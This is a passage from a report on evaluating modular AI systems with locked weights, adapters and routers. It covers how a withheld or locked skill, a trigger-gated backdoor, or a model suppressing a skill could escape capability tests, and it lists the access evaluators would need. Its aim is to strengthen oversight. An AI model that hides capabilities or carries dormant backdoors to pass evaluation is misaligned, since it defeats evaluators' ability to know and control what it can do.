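Wang and colleagues locked whole classifiers, and evaluators would immediately notice a classifier guessing at random. But if a developer withheld the weights for one skill from a chatbot that otherwise worked well, evaluators would see nothing wrong. It is unknown whether AdaLoc could lock a single skill without impairing the others.

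An evaluator needs the current key, because each retraining produces new key values and results from last month's key apply only to last month's model. An evaluator with both the old and new keys could limit the search for changes since the last test to a known 5% of the network, which would contain all of them.

### How separate modules could make inspection easier

Putting skills in separate modules could also make them easier to find. In an ordinary network, a single fact depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

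Hidden behaviour in such a network is hard to control without knowing its trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion weights. Steering based on the trigger worked better than steering based on general questions, which worked no better than steering in random directions. But someone who had downloaded a suspicious model would not know the trigger.

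Evaluators with a list of modules could bypass the router and run each module directly, without knowing what leads the router to it. In the CodeBot example, if a module shows its dangerous skill in 1 of 20 answers, exposing it with 95% probability would take about 60 direct calls, compared with 600,000 random prompts. Testing 100 modules would take 6,000 calls. Evaluators could also switch a module off and see which abilities disappear, as Roland and colleagues did with GRAM.

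This calculation assumes that the evaluators have prompts like those that reach each module in ordinary use. Prompts about poetry may reveal nothing unusual in a module for factory controllers. The calculation also assumes that each module works alone, which is true of only some designs. Factorized Skill Memory uses one adapter at a time, so evaluators could test its adapters separately. If a system can combine modules, evaluators may have to test combinations too, and 100 modules make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

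Chaudhry's system would be much harder to inspect. Its router can combine the adapters in more than $10^{131}$ ways, and no single adapter corresponds to a skill, so evaluators have no separate module to call.

A complete list of modules is only a starting point for finding a system's capabilities. A module's label describes what the developer meant to teach, so the label "factory controllers" could be accurate without mentioning attacks. A module could also contain a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger, even when evaluators bypass the router. The frozen base network has capabilities of its own that no module label describes.

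### The access evaluators would need

To use these advantages, evaluators would need more than the ability to send prompts.

| Access | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A complete list of modules, with digital fingerprints | Check that none is missing and that the tested versions are the ones in use |
| Control of the router | Run any module, or a chosen combination, on any input |
| A switch for each module | Compare the system's abilities with and without it |
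| Records of how often each module runs in ordinary use, and on what kinds of request | Find rarely used modules and write suitable prompts for them |
| Current access keys | Test the model that authorised users have |
| Copies without locks | Fine-tune the modules and the router to bring out hidden skills |
| Internal signals | Look for signs that a model is suppressing a skill |

Usage records would contain private requests, so a developer might have to supply summaries or invented examples instead. Fine-tuning an unlocked copy would not affect the lock on the released system.

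According to Greenblatt and colleagues, major AI companies were planning in 2024 to fine-tune models as part of their capability evaluations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic examines models' internal signals when investigating unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less.

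In both examples, developers examined their own models, so neither is evidence that outside evaluators can override a router, obtain every key or fine-tune a locked module. It is unclear whether any current evaluation gives outsiders all the access in the table. An evaluator who can only send prompts may not know that a system has separate modules.

A developer who will not grant that access could still publish how many times each module ran during testing. Programmers use similar records, called coverage reports, to find code that their tests never run. If a module's count were zero, evaluators would know that the tests provided no evidence about what it could do.
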